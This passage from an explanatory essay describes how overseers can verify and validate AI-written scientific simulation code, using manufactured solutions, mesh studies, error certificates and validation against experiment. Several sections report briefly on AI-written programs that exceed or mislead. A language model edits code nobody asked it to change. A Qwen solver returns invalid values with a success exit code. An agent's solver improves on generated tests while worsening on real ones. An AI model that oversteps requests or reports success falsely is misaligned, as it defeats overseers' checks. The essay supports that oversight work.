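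Together, the formulas have to use every term in the equation and every type of boundary condition in the real simulation. For the rod with heat loss, that means a formula that varies in time, curves along the rod and is not zero where the loss acts. If the real simulation fixes the temperature at one end and the heat flow at the other, the test has to do the same. Roache has seen a less accurate approximation at a single boundary point reduce a whole solution from second-order to first-order accuracy. A mistake in one part of the code therefore usually shows up, but only if the test runs that part.

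The program also has to accept a source term. Most established packages do, but a program that an AI wrote for the insulated rod probably does not, because nobody asked for one. The AI could add it later with one more term in the line of arithmetic, but the overseer would then be testing a different program from the one they received. It is simpler to ask for a source term in the original request and set it to zero for the real run. If the program has fixed boundary conditions, such as 0 °C at both ends, the overseer can choose a formula that already satisfies them.

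Burg's *Code Verification Using the Residual Formulation of the Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes a faster version of the test for programs that take days to run. The tester puts the known answer directly into the program's discrete equations and measures how far they are from balancing, without having to compute a converged solution. This requires access to those equations inside the code, so it works less well for an overseer who wants to treat the program as a black box.

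### Ten test problems for MOOSEnger

*MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used manufactured solutions to test an AI agent that writes input files for MOOSE. Its ten problems, all on a square, include heat conduction, fluid flow, elasticity and a moving phase boundary. The agent ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model much less capable than frontier models. The prompt gave it the equation, material values, source term, boundary conditions and exact solution, and the agent chose the mesh.

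Eight of the ten inputs ran and passed. The other two stopped with an error, so none produced a plausible wrong answer. In a diffusion problem with no fixed temperature at any edge, the agent set up the condition on the average value incorrectly, and the solver failed after 50 iterations. In the fluid-flow problem, the agent put function names where MOOSE requires numbers. A language model that compared the inputs with the requests had approved all ten.

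The pass mark was lenient. An input passed if its root-mean-square error over the square was at most 0.1. For one of the problems, the exact solution is sin(πx) sin(πy), which has a root-mean-square value of 0.5, so the test allowed an error of 20%. An input with a diffusion coefficient 20% too large would have passed. The 1% mistake from the table above would give an error of about 0.005, a twentieth of the limit. *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software* discusses this "tolerance problem", in which testers notice a mistake only if it pushes the output outside the accepted range.

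The measured errors are better evidence than the pass mark. For that same problem the error was 0.00016, too small to allow a 1% mistake in the coefficient unless a mesh error happened to cancel it. In one of the time-dependent diffusion problems it was 0.023, which could have come from large time steps or from a wrong term. Running the same input with smaller steps and a finer mesh would show which. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark is not a formal convergence study and plan to add one. Idaho National Laboratory's *Method of Manufactured Solutions (MMS)*, part of the MOOSE documentation, already has an example input for such a study.

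The benchmark also gave the agent the exact solution, because the input file itself had to compute the error. That was reasonable for measuring whether a model can turn a complete specification into a working file. But an overseer deciding whether to trust a particular file should withhold the exact solution from the agent and compute the error separately.

### Unlimited practice problems

*GAV* (Li and Mou, 2026) uses problems with known solutions to help an AI agent improve its solver. A generator trained on data from simulations or experiments produces new smooth solutions that resemble the data, and software differentiates each one to get the matching source term and boundary values. The agent receives the problem but not the solution, which a separate verifier holds, and gets back only its program's error and running time. The agent can request as many new problems as it wants, and the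 generator can search for problems on which the current program does badly.

In one experiment, agents developed a solver for two-dimensional flow around two obstacles. After five rounds, its average error on new generated problems was 0.10%, compared with 0.35% for the best of three established packages. Li and Mou then tested it on problems built without the generator, directly from numerical solutions the agents had not used. The error was 0.13%, so the solver's accuracy was not limited to generated problems.

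Li and Mou also tested how much the manufactured solutions helped. In a shorter experiment of three rounds, the agents' solver reached an error of 0.44% with exact reference answers from manufactured solutions, and 0.99% when Li and Mou solved the generated problems numerically to get the reference answers. The numerical solutions took extra computing time and contained errors of their own.

A large supply of problems can still be too narrow. Another task was to predict quantities such as density and electric field in a plasma, using data from NASA's ARTEMIS spacecraft. With GPT-6 Astra as the agent, the program's error on generated problems fell by 73% between the first round and the last, but its error on independent problems, made from spacecraft measurements the agent had not used, rose to 5.7 times its earlier value. If the overseer had tested this program only on generated problems,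 they would have approved a version that had become worse at its real task. The other five runs on plasma tasks improved on both kinds of problem.

Li and Mou prove a bound on how far the average error on generated problems can be from the average on real ones, but it applies only to a program chosen without using the test problems. Adding problems shrinks only part of the bound, and the rest depends on how closely the generator matches reality.

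GAV also measures accuracy but not the order of accuracy, so a program with a small wrong term could score well if its other errors were small. An overseer could add a refinement study at the end with little extra work, since the exact solutions already exist.

### Auditing solvers that train an AI

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, used manufactured solutions to test the programs that an AI learns from. They trained language models to write solvers, and the models began by imitating 71 existing programs for eight families of equations. A bug in those programs could end up in everything the models write afterwards.

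For Burgers' equation, they report results for six solvers. Two that should be first-order had observed orders of 0.99 and 1.00, and three that should be second-order had 1.97, 1.99 and 1.99. The sixth uses a method whose error falls faster than any fixed power of the spacing, and the error had already reached its floor. For Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous rock, they checked the discretisation that all eight solvers in that family share. Refining the mesh from 16 to 128 cells along each side cut the error by a factor of 64, which is exactly second order. Their procedure applies manufactured solutions to all eight families, and they publish these results as representative.

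They also checked self-convergence, which compares a program's results on successive meshes and needs no known answer. Cai and colleagues note that manufactured solutions detect sign errors and similar bugs that self-convergence cannot. For example, the program with the wrong coefficient in the table above gives midpoint values of 0.9983, 0.9921 and 0.9906. The differences between successive values are 0.0061 and 0.0015, a ratio of about four, so a self-convergence study would find second-order convergence even though the program is converging to the wrong answer.

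The collection also includes a Darcy solver with "geometric multigrid" in its name that, according to its description, uses conjugate gradients instead. Testing it against a known answer would not reveal the mismatch, because both methods solve the same equations and give the same result. The mismatch matters only to someone who chose the program for its speed.

### Simulations without a differential equation

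A simulation of a hospital ward draws random arrival times and lengths of stay, and keeps track of who is in which bed. It has no mesh and no differential equation to which a source term could be added, so the tester has to simplify the model until a formula from queueing theory applies.

For example, suppose patients arrive at random, four a day on average, and stay seven days on average. If the ward never runs out of beds, the average number of patients is 4 × 7 = 28, and the number on any day follows a Poisson distribution, however the lengths of stay vary. The overseer can set the number of beds to 10,000, run the model, and compare its average and distribution with these known answers.

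The main error is now random variation, which shrinks much more slowly than discretisation error. Halving it takes a run four times as long. If a bug makes every stay 1% too long, the average rises from 28 to 28.28. With exponentially distributed stays, the run has to cover about 120 simulated years before that difference is three times the typical random error. A computer can simulate a simple ward for that long in seconds or minutes, but a short test run would probably miss the bug.

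A team of health researchers used a language model to rebuild two published healthcare simulations, one of them with an acute stroke unit and a rehabilitation ward. Python Health Data Science's *Testing* describes how they checked the code after each round of generation. At first they read it for logical errors and calls to functions that don't exist. Reading became too difficult once the model was modifying existing code, because it could remove or change things nobody had asked it to. From the eleventh round of the second simulation, they used a tool that highlights every difference between two versions of the code.

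They then ran the model on cases with predictable results, such as zero or extremely long stays and only some types of patient arriving. A ward where everybody stays for zero days should be empty. They tested the stroke unit and the rehabilitation ward separately, checked individual equations against expected values, and repeated the earlier tests in each round. After finishing a model, they automated the tests that had a clear pass mark.

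These tests have the same weakness as the test of flow along a straight pipe, because most of them switch off parts of the model. Testing two wards separately does not check how patients move from one to the other. When several wards with limited beds affect each other, there is usually no formula to compare with. Finally, the team gave a second modeller the original journal articles, the code, the tests and every prompt, to look for errors that the first modeller or the language model had missed.

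## Estimating the error of a single run

A program that passes the tests in the previous section can still give a poor answer to the real problem, because the mesh may be too coarse. The correct rod program was off by almost three degrees when it divided the rod into only four segments. A real problem usually has no known exact answer to compare against, so engineers run the simulation on several meshes and estimate the remaining error from how the results change. This is called a mesh convergence study, and it is the main tool of solution verification.

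### Three meshes and an extrapolation

The study relies on the same rule as before, that a program's error is close to C × hᵖ once the spacing h is small. The exact answer is now unknown, along with C and p, but three runs are enough to find all three. Call the results f₁ on the finest mesh, f₂ on the middle one and f₃ on the coarsest, with the spacing shrinking by the same factor r each time. The observed order is:

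p = log[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / log(r)

The estimate of the exact answer is:

f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1)

Engineers call the second formula Richardson extrapolation, after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it in 1910 to calculate the stresses in a masonry dam. A tutorial on NASA's website, NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, uses an air inlet as an example. The inlet's pressure recovery, the share of the air's pressure that it preserves, is 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on three meshes, each with half the spacing of the last. The changes are 0.00676 and 0.00196, so p is 1.79, a little below the theoretical 2, and the extrapolated answer is 0.97130.

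Roache devised the grid convergence index (GCI) so that engineers could report the remaining error in a uniform way:

GCI = Fₛ × |(f₁ − f₂) / f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

With a safety factor Fₛ of 1.25, the index for the inlet is 0.10%, so the result on the finest mesh should be within about 0.1% of the value it is converging to.

Dividing by rᵖ − 1 matters because the change between two meshes can be much smaller than the error. If the correct program for the heated rod goes from 40 segments to 42, its midpoint value changes by 0.005%, but the remaining error is ten times larger. An AI that reports a tiny change on a finer mesh may have made the mesh only slightly finer.

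The extrapolated error needs a safety factor because it is a best guess, too small about as often as it is too large. Phillips and Roy (2014), in *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, tested this on about 1.6 million estimates from flow problems, nearly all of which had known answers. Without a safety factor, the estimate was at least as large as the true error only 49.8% of the time, while engineers usually aim for 95%.

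Roache recommends a factor of 3 when there are only two meshes, and 1.25 for careful studies with three or more. The lower factor also requires the observed order to be near the theoretical one. Phillips and Roy tested a version of this rule for second-order codes, with a factor of 1.25 when the observed order is between 1.8 and 2.2 and a factor of 3 otherwise. It covered the true error 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% for a fixed factor of 1.25 with the order averaged over the whole problem.

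Practice is often looser than this. The procedure in the Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* uses a safety factor of 1.25 throughout, even in a worked example where the observed order is only 0.75. The error band in that example is 1.1%, but a factor of 3 would have made it 2.6%. The procedure is strict in other ways, requiring authors to cite earlier verification of the code and recommending that each mesh be more than 1.3 times finer than the last.

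### When the meshes are too coarse

All of these formulas assume that the meshes are in the asymptotic range, meaning they are fine enough for the error to shrink at its theoretical rate. The tutorial tests this by computing the index for both pairs of meshes and checking that the larger is about rᵖ times the smaller. For the inlet, the larger index divided by rᵖ times the smaller is 1.002, which the tutorial takes as a sign that the meshes are well within the range. But when p comes from the same three results, this ratio simplifies to f₁/f₂, so it is close to 1 whenever the last refinement changed the result very little. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one is more informative.

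Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, gives an example where the choice of factor decides whether the study is right. (A PDE is a partial differential equation, such as the heat equation.) The problem comes from pulsed field ablation, a heart treatment that kills small areas of muscle with strong electric fields. A metal electrode, 1.25 mm in radius and 3 mm long, touches heart muscle and is surrounded by blood, which conducts electricity 2.8 times as well. The boundary, 50 mm away, is grounded at 0 volts. The program solves for the voltage u everywhere:

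∇·(σ∇u) = 0

Here σ is the conductivity, and the equation means that no charge builds up anywhere. It has the same form as the equation for a steady temperature. One output is the impedance, which is the voltage divided by the current. For this electrode it is 93.9503 ohms.

At the electrode's corners, where the metal meets an insulator, the voltage changes too sharply for an evenly spaced mesh to capture well. Dovelos ran FEniCSx, a widely used finite element package, on three meshes that were not refined towards the corners. The results converged smoothly, with an observed order of 1.09. With a safety factor of 1.25, the error band ran from 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms, just short of the true value. With a factor of 3, it would have run from about 93.3 to 94.2 and included it. Elements of this kind reach about fourth order when the mesh resolves the corners, so an engineer who followed Roache's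 rule would have chosen 3, while a pipeline that always applied 1.25 would have reported a band that missed the true value.

Sometimes the results don't converge. In an earlier paper, *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026), Dovelos computed the average field in a thin ring of tissue at the electrode's edge. On evenly spaced meshes, each refinement changed the result more than the previous one, which makes the index invalid. Calculating it anyway would give a band of 5,690 to 5,727 volts per centimetre, which misses the true value of between 5,664 and 5,675.

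People sometimes calculate an error index even when the changes between meshes are growing. *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026), a study of flow through porous catalysts, reports an index for a result that changed by 0.0009 on the first refinement and by 0.0037 on the second, but describes the index as a practical indicator, not a rigorous estimate. Some flow models have no limit to converge to, because they treat eddies smaller than the mesh separately, so refining the mesh changes the equations as well as the error.

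### A program that converges to the wrong answer

As the previous section showed, the rod program with a coefficient 1% too large seems to converge at second order, although its midpoint value should be 1. The extrapolation and the error band don't expose the mistake either:

| Spacing | Correct program | Coefficient 1% too large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00827 | 0.99828 |
| 0.05 | 1.00206 | 0.99214 |
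| 0.025 | 1.00051 | 0.99061 |
| Observed order | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Extrapolated answer | 1.0000 | 0.9901 |
| GCI, factor 1.25 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| True error on the finest mesh | 0.05% | 0.94% |

The faulty program's true error is about fifteen times its error band, and a safety factor of 3 would only widen the band to 0.15%. Each of its results is the correct program's result divided by 1.01, so the differences between results all shrink in the same proportion, and the order and the index are exactly the same for both programs. The study can be used to estimate how far a result is from the value the program converges to, but not to check whether that value is correct.

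A mesh study can still reveal some bugs. The program with the spacing bug gives an observed order of 0.8, well below the theoretical 2.

Refinement is a stronger test when there is an independent reference answer. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI-written flow simulations, counts a solver as successful only if it runs, comes close to a reference solution, and gets closer as the mesh and time step shrink. The accuracy requirement alone allows errors of about 30%. But the program with the wrong coefficient would fail the convergence requirement, because its error grows as the mesh gets finer.

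### Bounding the answer from both sides

In Dovelos's alternative, the solver returns its answer with a certificate, which is extra output that a small independent program can use to compute a guaranteed bound on the error. The certificate uses the physics of electric power, which a simple wire can illustrate.

The wire is one metre long and has 1 volt across it. In suitable units, its first half has conductivity 1 and its second half has conductivity 3, so its impedance is 0.5/1 + 0.5/3 = 0.667. Someone who didn't know this could bound it as follows:

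1. Guess the voltage along the wire, making sure it is right at both ends. The true voltage uses less power than any other guess that meets this condition. At 1 volt, the impedance is 1 divided by the power, so any guess gives a lower bound on the impedance. If the voltage falls evenly, the power is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the impedance is at least 0.5. If 0.7 volts fall across the first half, the power is 1.52, and the impedance is at least 0.658.
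2. Guess a current that conserves charge, so that whatever flows into any part of the wire flows out again. Among such currents with the same total, the true one uses the least power. For a total of 1, the power equals the impedance, so any guess gives an upper bound. A wire allows only one such current, the same everywhere, and the upper bound is exactly 0.667. In heart tissue, the current can spread out in many ways, and a poor guess gives a higher bound.

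Suppose a faulty program assumes that the whole wire has conductivity 3. It computes a voltage that falls evenly along the wire and reports an impedance of 0.333. A mesh study would not reveal the error, because the program gives the same result on every mesh. But the checker calculates the power from this voltage using the conductivities in the specification and finds that the impedance is at least 0.5, which proves that 0.333 is wrong.

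For the electrode, the solver returns a voltage v over the whole region and a current F. A theorem that Prager and Synge published in 1947 relates their errors:

(error of v)² + (error of F)² = (mismatch between v and F)²

The mismatch is the difference between F and σ∇v, the current that v implies. The formula uses the same power-like measure for the sizes of the mismatch and the two errors. It is Pythagoras' theorem, because the two errors are perpendicular when v has the right boundary values and F conserves charge. The exact solution appears only on the left-hand side, so the checker can calculate the right-hand side without knowing it. A small mismatch proves that both v and F are accurate.

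The checker first tests whether the mesh fits the specified geometry and whether the voltage and current meet the boundary conditions exactly. The certificate stores the current in a form that conserves charge, so the checker doesn't have to test for that. It then calculates the power and the mismatch, storing each number with a bound on its rounding error so that the final bounds include rounding. The written specification takes about 220 lines of Python and the checker about 790. The overseer has to trust these and two standard libraries, but not the solver. A faster version of the checker adds about 600 lines and takes 1.1 seconds on a problem that takes 9.5 seconds to solve.

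Each run that produces valid output has one of four results:

- Rejected: the voltage or current breaks a boundary condition.
- Refuted: the impedance the program reports is outside the proven bounds.
- Unsupported: the reported impedance is inside the bounds, but they are too far apart to prove it to 0.1%.
- Certified: the bounds prove the reported impedance to 0.1%.

Most programs, including the AI-written ones in Dovelos's tests, return only a voltage. A separate program, the adapter, then has to find a good current, which takes about as much computing as solving the original problem. This is more useful than running a second solver, because the certificate gives bounds that are valid even if the solver and the adapter are both poor, while the overseer can't tell which of two disagreeing solvers is wrong.

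### Five planted bugs and three AI-written solvers

Dovelos planted five one-line bugs, one at a time, in a correct solver and ran each version with mesh spacings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 mm:

| Bug | Reported impedance (true value 93.95 Ω) | Mesh study | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 Ω | converges | rejected |
| Only the electrode's bottom face at the set voltage | 390.9 Ω | converges | rejected |
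| Conductivities of blood and muscle swapped | 136.7 Ω | converges | refuted (88.62 to 93.98) |
| Points not weighted by their distance from the axis | 0.393 Ω | converges | refuted (40.34 to 93.98) |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 Ω | converges | refuted (93.90 to 93.98) |

All five versions pass the mesh study, but the certificate flags all five. The insulated boundary would be the hardest to notice, because the impedance is off by only 0.2%.

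The electrode's corners also lower the order of correct programs, so the observed orders, between about 1.2 and 1.8, don't by themselves indicate a mistake. In the earlier paper, Dovelos refined the meshes towards the corners and tested two of the same mistakes, the swapped conductivities and the missing weight, in a different solver. Both faulty versions converged at about fourth order, as the correct version did, with narrow error bands around their wrong answers.

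The checks in earlier sections would also catch some of the bugs. Comparing the program with the request could reveal the insulated boundary and the swapped conductivities. A manufactured solution could reveal the missing weight. The missing 2π is easier to overlook because the mistake is in the step that turns voltages into an impedance. The voltages themselves are correct, so a test that compared only those would miss the error.

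Dovelos also asked language models to write solvers from the same specification:

- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct program of 88 lines. It reported 93.8997 ohms, and the certificate proved this to within 0.1%. This is the program in which Dovelos planted the five bugs.
- Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, wrote 814 lines that never solve the equation. The program sets the electrode to the right voltage but leaves that voltage out of the equations for everywhere else, so the voltage drops to zero right next to the metal. The impedance is too small by a factor of 1.5 million, but it changes smoothly from mesh to mesh, with an observed order of 1.2. The certificate's bounds ran from 0.00006 to 94 ohms, which left the result unsupported.
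- A second Qwen program, of 542 lines, produced equations with no unique solution and returned "not a number" in place of the voltages. It still ended with the exit code that means success, so a pipeline that checked only the exit code would have accepted it.

An engineer who expected tens of ohms would have noticed the Qwen program's tiny impedance at once, but the same rough check would have missed four of the five planted bugs.

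Three programs and five bugs are too few to estimate how often AI-written solvers fail, or how often a certificate would catch them. The comparison between the models isn't fair either, because one is a frontier model and the other runs on a laptop. The bounds are proven and don't depend on who wrote the solver. In a test of this, FEniCSx produced a voltage and a current for the same problem, and its bounds agreed with those of Dovelos's own solver to nine decimal places. But the checker, the adapter and Dovelos's solver share the code that locates the boundaries, so a mistake there would affect all three.

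The main limitation is that the theorem applies only to linear, steady equations, so it doesn't cover the cooling rod, whose temperature changes over time, or most fluid flow. Dovelos expects the method to extend to three dimensions and to tissue whose conductivity rises with the field, but has tested it only on electrodes with a simple symmetrical shape.

The bounds can also be wide. In the earlier paper, the certificate for the field in one small ring of tissue, on meshes refined towards the corners, guaranteed only that the error was at most 7%. A mesh study on the same meshes gave a band of about 0.00001%, which was consistent with the true value. On evenly spaced meshes, the certificate for the ring at the electrode's edge ran from 3,306 to 8,027 volts per centimetre. That range is too wide to be useful, but it contains the true value, unlike the mesh study's band on those meshes.

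A certificate does not show whether the specification describes a real heart. If the specification has the wrong conductivity for muscle, the checker will certify the solution to the wrong problem just as tightly. But a certificate can help find the source of a disagreement between models. For a catheter with two electrodes at 500 volts, Dovelos proved that the treated area is between 2.75 and 3.00 mm deep for any plausible ratio of conductivities, while a published model gives 2.28 mm. Numerical error in Dovelos's calculation cannot explain the gap, so the two models must differ in their assumptions, or the published one must have a numerical error.

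### Neural networks in place of solvers

Some AI systems, called surrogates, are neural networks trained on solved examples. They can predict a simulation's result in milliseconds without solving the equations. A surrogate has no mesh to refine, so a mesh study cannot estimate its error.

The usual substitute is a conformal interval. The developer sets aside some solved examples, measures the network's errors on them, and finds the margin that covers, say, 90% of those errors. Every new prediction then gets the same margin. The coverage is guaranteed on average if the new cases come from the same range as the examples.

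Dovelos compared conformal intervals with certificates for two neural network surrogates of the electrode problem. One network took the ratio of the two conductivities as its input and was trained on 17 solved cases. The other also took the length of the electrode and was trained on 64. Both networks predict a voltage and a current that exactly meet the conditions for a certificate, so no adapter is necessary, and a more accurate prediction gives a tighter error bound.

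| | Tests | True impedance inside the 90% conformal interval | True impedance inside the certified bounds | Width of the certified bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 18 | 17 | 18 | at most 0.002% |
| Outside the training range | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0.3% to 25% |

The theory of conformal intervals does not guarantee coverage outside the training range, so the zero coverage there does not contradict it. But an overseer could be misled, because the interval looks the same whether the input is inside or outside that range. For inputs outside it, the errors were at least nine times the margin. The certified bounds, by contrast, widened as the predictions got worse.

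Certificates were too wide to be useful for another kind of surrogate, a neural operator that predicts the voltage at every mesh point separately. Its typical error was only 0.36 millivolts on a 1-volt problem, but the proven bounds were more than a thousand times wider than the impedance. The certificate's mesh has cells as thin as a nanometre near the corners, and an error of a tenth of a millivolt across such a cell implies a very large electric field, and so a very large power. The bounds were still valid, and the impedance calculated from the predicted voltages was 98% too low.

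### Putting the answer back into the equation

The cheapest check needs only one run. An exact solution makes the two sides of the equation balance everywhere, so a tester can put the computed solution into the equation and measure the imbalance, called the residual. Du, Sun and Yang (2026), in *AutoNumerics*, use it in a system of AI agents that writes solvers from descriptions in ordinary language. When the exact answer is known, the system measures the error directly. When it is not, the system uses the relative residual:

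residual = ‖L(u) − f‖ / ‖f‖

L(u) is the left-hand side of the equation for the computed solution u, f is the source term, and the double bars denote overall size. Each generated solver must compute and return its own residual. For one problem, a pattern drifting at constant speed, the system ran five candidate solvers and chose the one with the smallest residual, about 10⁻¹⁴. The others ranged from 0.002 to more than 30,000, which made it easy to detect a solver whose solution had blown up.

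A small residual is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the residual depends on which equation the tester uses. The faulty rod program solves its own discrete equations almost exactly on any mesh, so a residual calculated from them would be close to zero. A residual calculated from the requested equation, −u″ = f, would be 1%, the error in the coefficient. In AutoNumerics, the residual for Burgers' equation was about 10⁻¹³ with a finite difference scheme, whose discretisation error is normally far larger. That residual probably measured how well the solver had solved its own discrete equations. Roache complains of the same confusion in papers that call a method more accurate when it only reaches a small residual faster.

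Even with the right equation, the residual is not proportional to the error. Suppose two programs solve −u″ = π² sin(πx). Program C's answer is 4% too large everywhere, so its residual is 4%. Program D's answer is the correct solution plus a fine ripple, 0.001 × sin(20πx). Differentiating the ripple twice multiplies it by (20π)², so D's residual is 40%, although its error never exceeds 0.1%. A system that kept the answer with the smaller residual would choose C, which is much less accurate.

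The residual also does not measure errors in the boundary and initial conditions, so those need a separate check. A temperature of zero everywhere satisfies the heat equation exactly, but it is the wrong answer for a rod that starts at 100 °C in the middle.

Residuals become more useful when engineers need many similar runs. Roache suggests using full mesh studies to relate an easily computed indicator to the error in the quantity of interest, such as the lift on a wing. Engineers could then rely on the indicator alone for hundreds or thousands of nearby problems. For the electrode, the mismatch in a certificate can also be computed easily from a single run, and the theorem turns it into a bound without this calibration.

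## Comparing the simulation with experiment

A program that simulates an insulated rod can encode exactly the equation the overseer asked for, pass every manufactured-solution test, converge at second order, and still be wrong by 12 degrees because the real rod's sides are not insulated. Finding that error requires measuring the rod's temperature. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify codes and solutions with a high degree of confidence, and that validating the mathematical model is the major bottleneck.

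### Experiments designed to test a model

A validation experiment aims to test a model, whereas most experiments aim to discover something about nature or find out whether a product works. The experimenters therefore have to measure the model's inputs as carefully as its output. For the rod, they would record the temperature of both ends throughout the experiment, the starting temperature at several points, the air temperature and the diffusivity of that particular rod. If they measured only the temperature at the middle and it differed from the program's prediction, nobody could tell whether the program lacked a heat-loss term or the ice water had warmed up.

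Published data rarely come with this much detail. Aeschliman, Oberkampf and Blottner write that comparing a code with published data from experiments done for other purposes is common but generally difficult and unsatisfactory. They want code developers and experimenters to plan the tests together.

Engineers can seldom run such an experiment on a whole aircraft or power station, so they work up a ladder of tests. For the cooling of a power converter, the rungs might be:

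1. Unit problems, which isolate a single effect, such as conduction along an insulated bar.
2. Benchmark cases, which combine two or three effects in a simple shape, such as a finned plate in a steady stream of air.
3. Subsystem cases, which use real parts, such as the converter's heat sink clamped to a heater with its fan running.
4. The complete system, which is the converter in its case, doing its job.

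Near the bottom of the validation hierarchy, experimenters can control and measure almost everything. Near the top, they have fewer tests, fewer sensors and less knowledge of the conditions. Agreement at the top alone is weak evidence, because a model with too much heat conduction and too little airflow can still give the right temperature. Tests at the bottom are also needed, but they don't show whether the model captures how the effects interact.

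ASME's guide for solid mechanics recommends validating a model in stages, from components up to the full system. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) reports that published validation work often compares a model with measurements on one stylised benchmark, and seldom moves from components to systems or accounts for the various sources of uncertainty.

### Separating the model's error from noise

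A simulated value and a measured one almost never agree exactly, so the engineer has to work out how much of the difference comes from the model. ASME's V&V 20 standard gives a method for doing this in fluid flow and heat transfer. According to *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, by Coleman, who chaired the committee, the standard grew out of a US Navy research programme in the late 1990s on whether engineers could trust flow codes to design the next generation of ships.

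Call the simulated value S and the measured value D. Each is the true value plus some errors, written δ:

S = true value + δ_model + δ_input + δ_num

D = true value + δ_D

The four errors come from the model's assumptions, the uncertain inputs, the numerical solution and the measurement. Subtracting one line from the other removes the true value, which nobody knows:

E = S − D = δ_model + (δ_input + δ_num − δ_D)

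Nobody knows the three errors in the brackets either, but engineers can estimate a typical size for each, called its standard uncertainty u. If the errors are independent, their squares add up to give the validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model's error then lies roughly between E − u_val and E + u_val.

Suppose a program predicts a temperature of 37 °C at the middle of the rod. A mesh study gives a numerical uncertainty of 1 °C. The 5% uncertainty in the diffusivity changes the prediction by about 2 °C, and the thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C. The validation uncertainty is √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 °C.

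If the thermometer reads 35 °C, E is 2 °C and the model's error is between −1 and 5 °C. The engineer cannot tell E from noise, but the model could still be wrong. For example, if the insulation let through a third of the heat that bare sides would lose, the model's error would be 4.8 °C, which is inside the range.

If the thermometer reads 28 °C, E is 9 °C and the model's error is between 6 and 12 °C. The range excludes zero, so the engineer knows the model is wrong. Bare sides would cause an error of about 12 °C, the top of the range.

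These ranges extend one standard uncertainty on each side, so the true model error will sometimes fall outside them. For 95% confidence, an engineer who can assume that the errors are normally distributed would double u_val, which widens the second range to 3–15 °C.

A better thermometer would not help much. Cutting its uncertainty from 2 to 0.5 °C would only reduce u_val from 3 to 2.3 °C, because the diffusivity would still be uncertain. If the experimenters also measured the bar's diffusivity, so that the inputs contributed 0.5 °C, and a finer mesh cut the numerical part to 0.1 °C, u_val would be 0.7 °C. A difference of 2 °C would then mean a model error between 1.3 and 2.7 °C.

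Poor measurements make it easier for a model to look right. With a thermometer accurate only to 10 °C, u_val would be just over 10 °C, and even a 9 °C difference between simulation and experiment would fall within it. An overseer should therefore ask how large u_val is before being reassured by agreement. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates a model's error and is not a pass/fail exercise.

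The simple formula fails when the simulation and the data share an error. If the same miscalibrated thermometer measured both the end temperatures that went into the program and the temperature in the middle, its error would appear in both S and D and partly cancel. The standard has a longer formula for such cases, and it also covers experiments where the measured value is itself calculated with a model, such as the heat flowing into the wall of a combustion duct, worked out from thermometers on the outside.

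### Fitting the data is not predicting them

All of this assumes that nobody has calibrated the model, that is, adjusted it to match the measurement. Calibration is often necessary because engineers cannot always measure the stiffness of a joint or derive the constants in a turbulence model. But Roache (2008), in *Validation*, insists that "calibration is not validation", and that validation requires testing the calibrated model against data not used to tune it.

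Calibration can be badly misleading, as in the example of the rod. If the insulation leaks as before, the thermometer reads 32.5 °C. A program with no term for heat loss also gives 32.5 °C if its diffusivity is raised by 14%, and it then matches the real rod at every point and every moment. Leaking sides and faster conduction both shrink the half sine wave at a steady rate without changing its shape, so readings from this rod could not distinguish them, however many thermometers were added.

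After 250 seconds, the middle of a rod one metre long is really at 68.1 °C, but the tuned program gives 75.5 °C. Heat loss through the sides does not depend on the rod's length, but conduction to the ends does, so the 14% correction is wrong for any length other than the one it was tuned on.

The prediction for the longer rod is an extrapolation. If experimenters had tested rods of 0.4 and 0.6 metres, a prediction for half a metre would fall between tested cases, and they would have good reason to trust it. Most engineering design stays inside the tested range. A crash simulation of a new car body goes partly outside it, and a safety study of a reactor accident may be entirely outside it. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009) limits its scope to a specified variable at a specified validation point, so it does not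 cover predictions beyond the test.

### The objection that nobody can validate a model of nature

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system. Their examples come from groundwater and geochemistry, where governments use models to judge whether a site can hold nuclear waste safely.

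They start from the fact that every prediction depends on many assumptions besides the main theory, such as how easily water moves through rock that nobody has drilled. In a natural system, nobody knows all of these completely, so the system is "open". If a prediction fails, it may be impossible to tell which part of the model is wrong. If it succeeds, a different model might have given the same output, or two errors might have cancelled. The tuned rod program is an example of both.

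A successful prediction does not logically imply that the model is true. Suppose somebody says that they will stay at home if it rains. Finding them at home does not show that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues therefore say that a match with data can only *confirm* a model, which means making it more probable. More matches, and more varied ones, support the model more strongly but cannot prove it.

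Oreskes and colleagues also criticise a common way of testing models. Hydrologists would tune a model on half of their data and check it against the other half. The check usually went badly, so they tuned the model again, and the second half became part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". One review of five studies supports their suspicion. The studies compared such models' forecasts with what then happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Sometimes the model left out an important process, and sometimes conditions changed in ways that the modellers had not expected.

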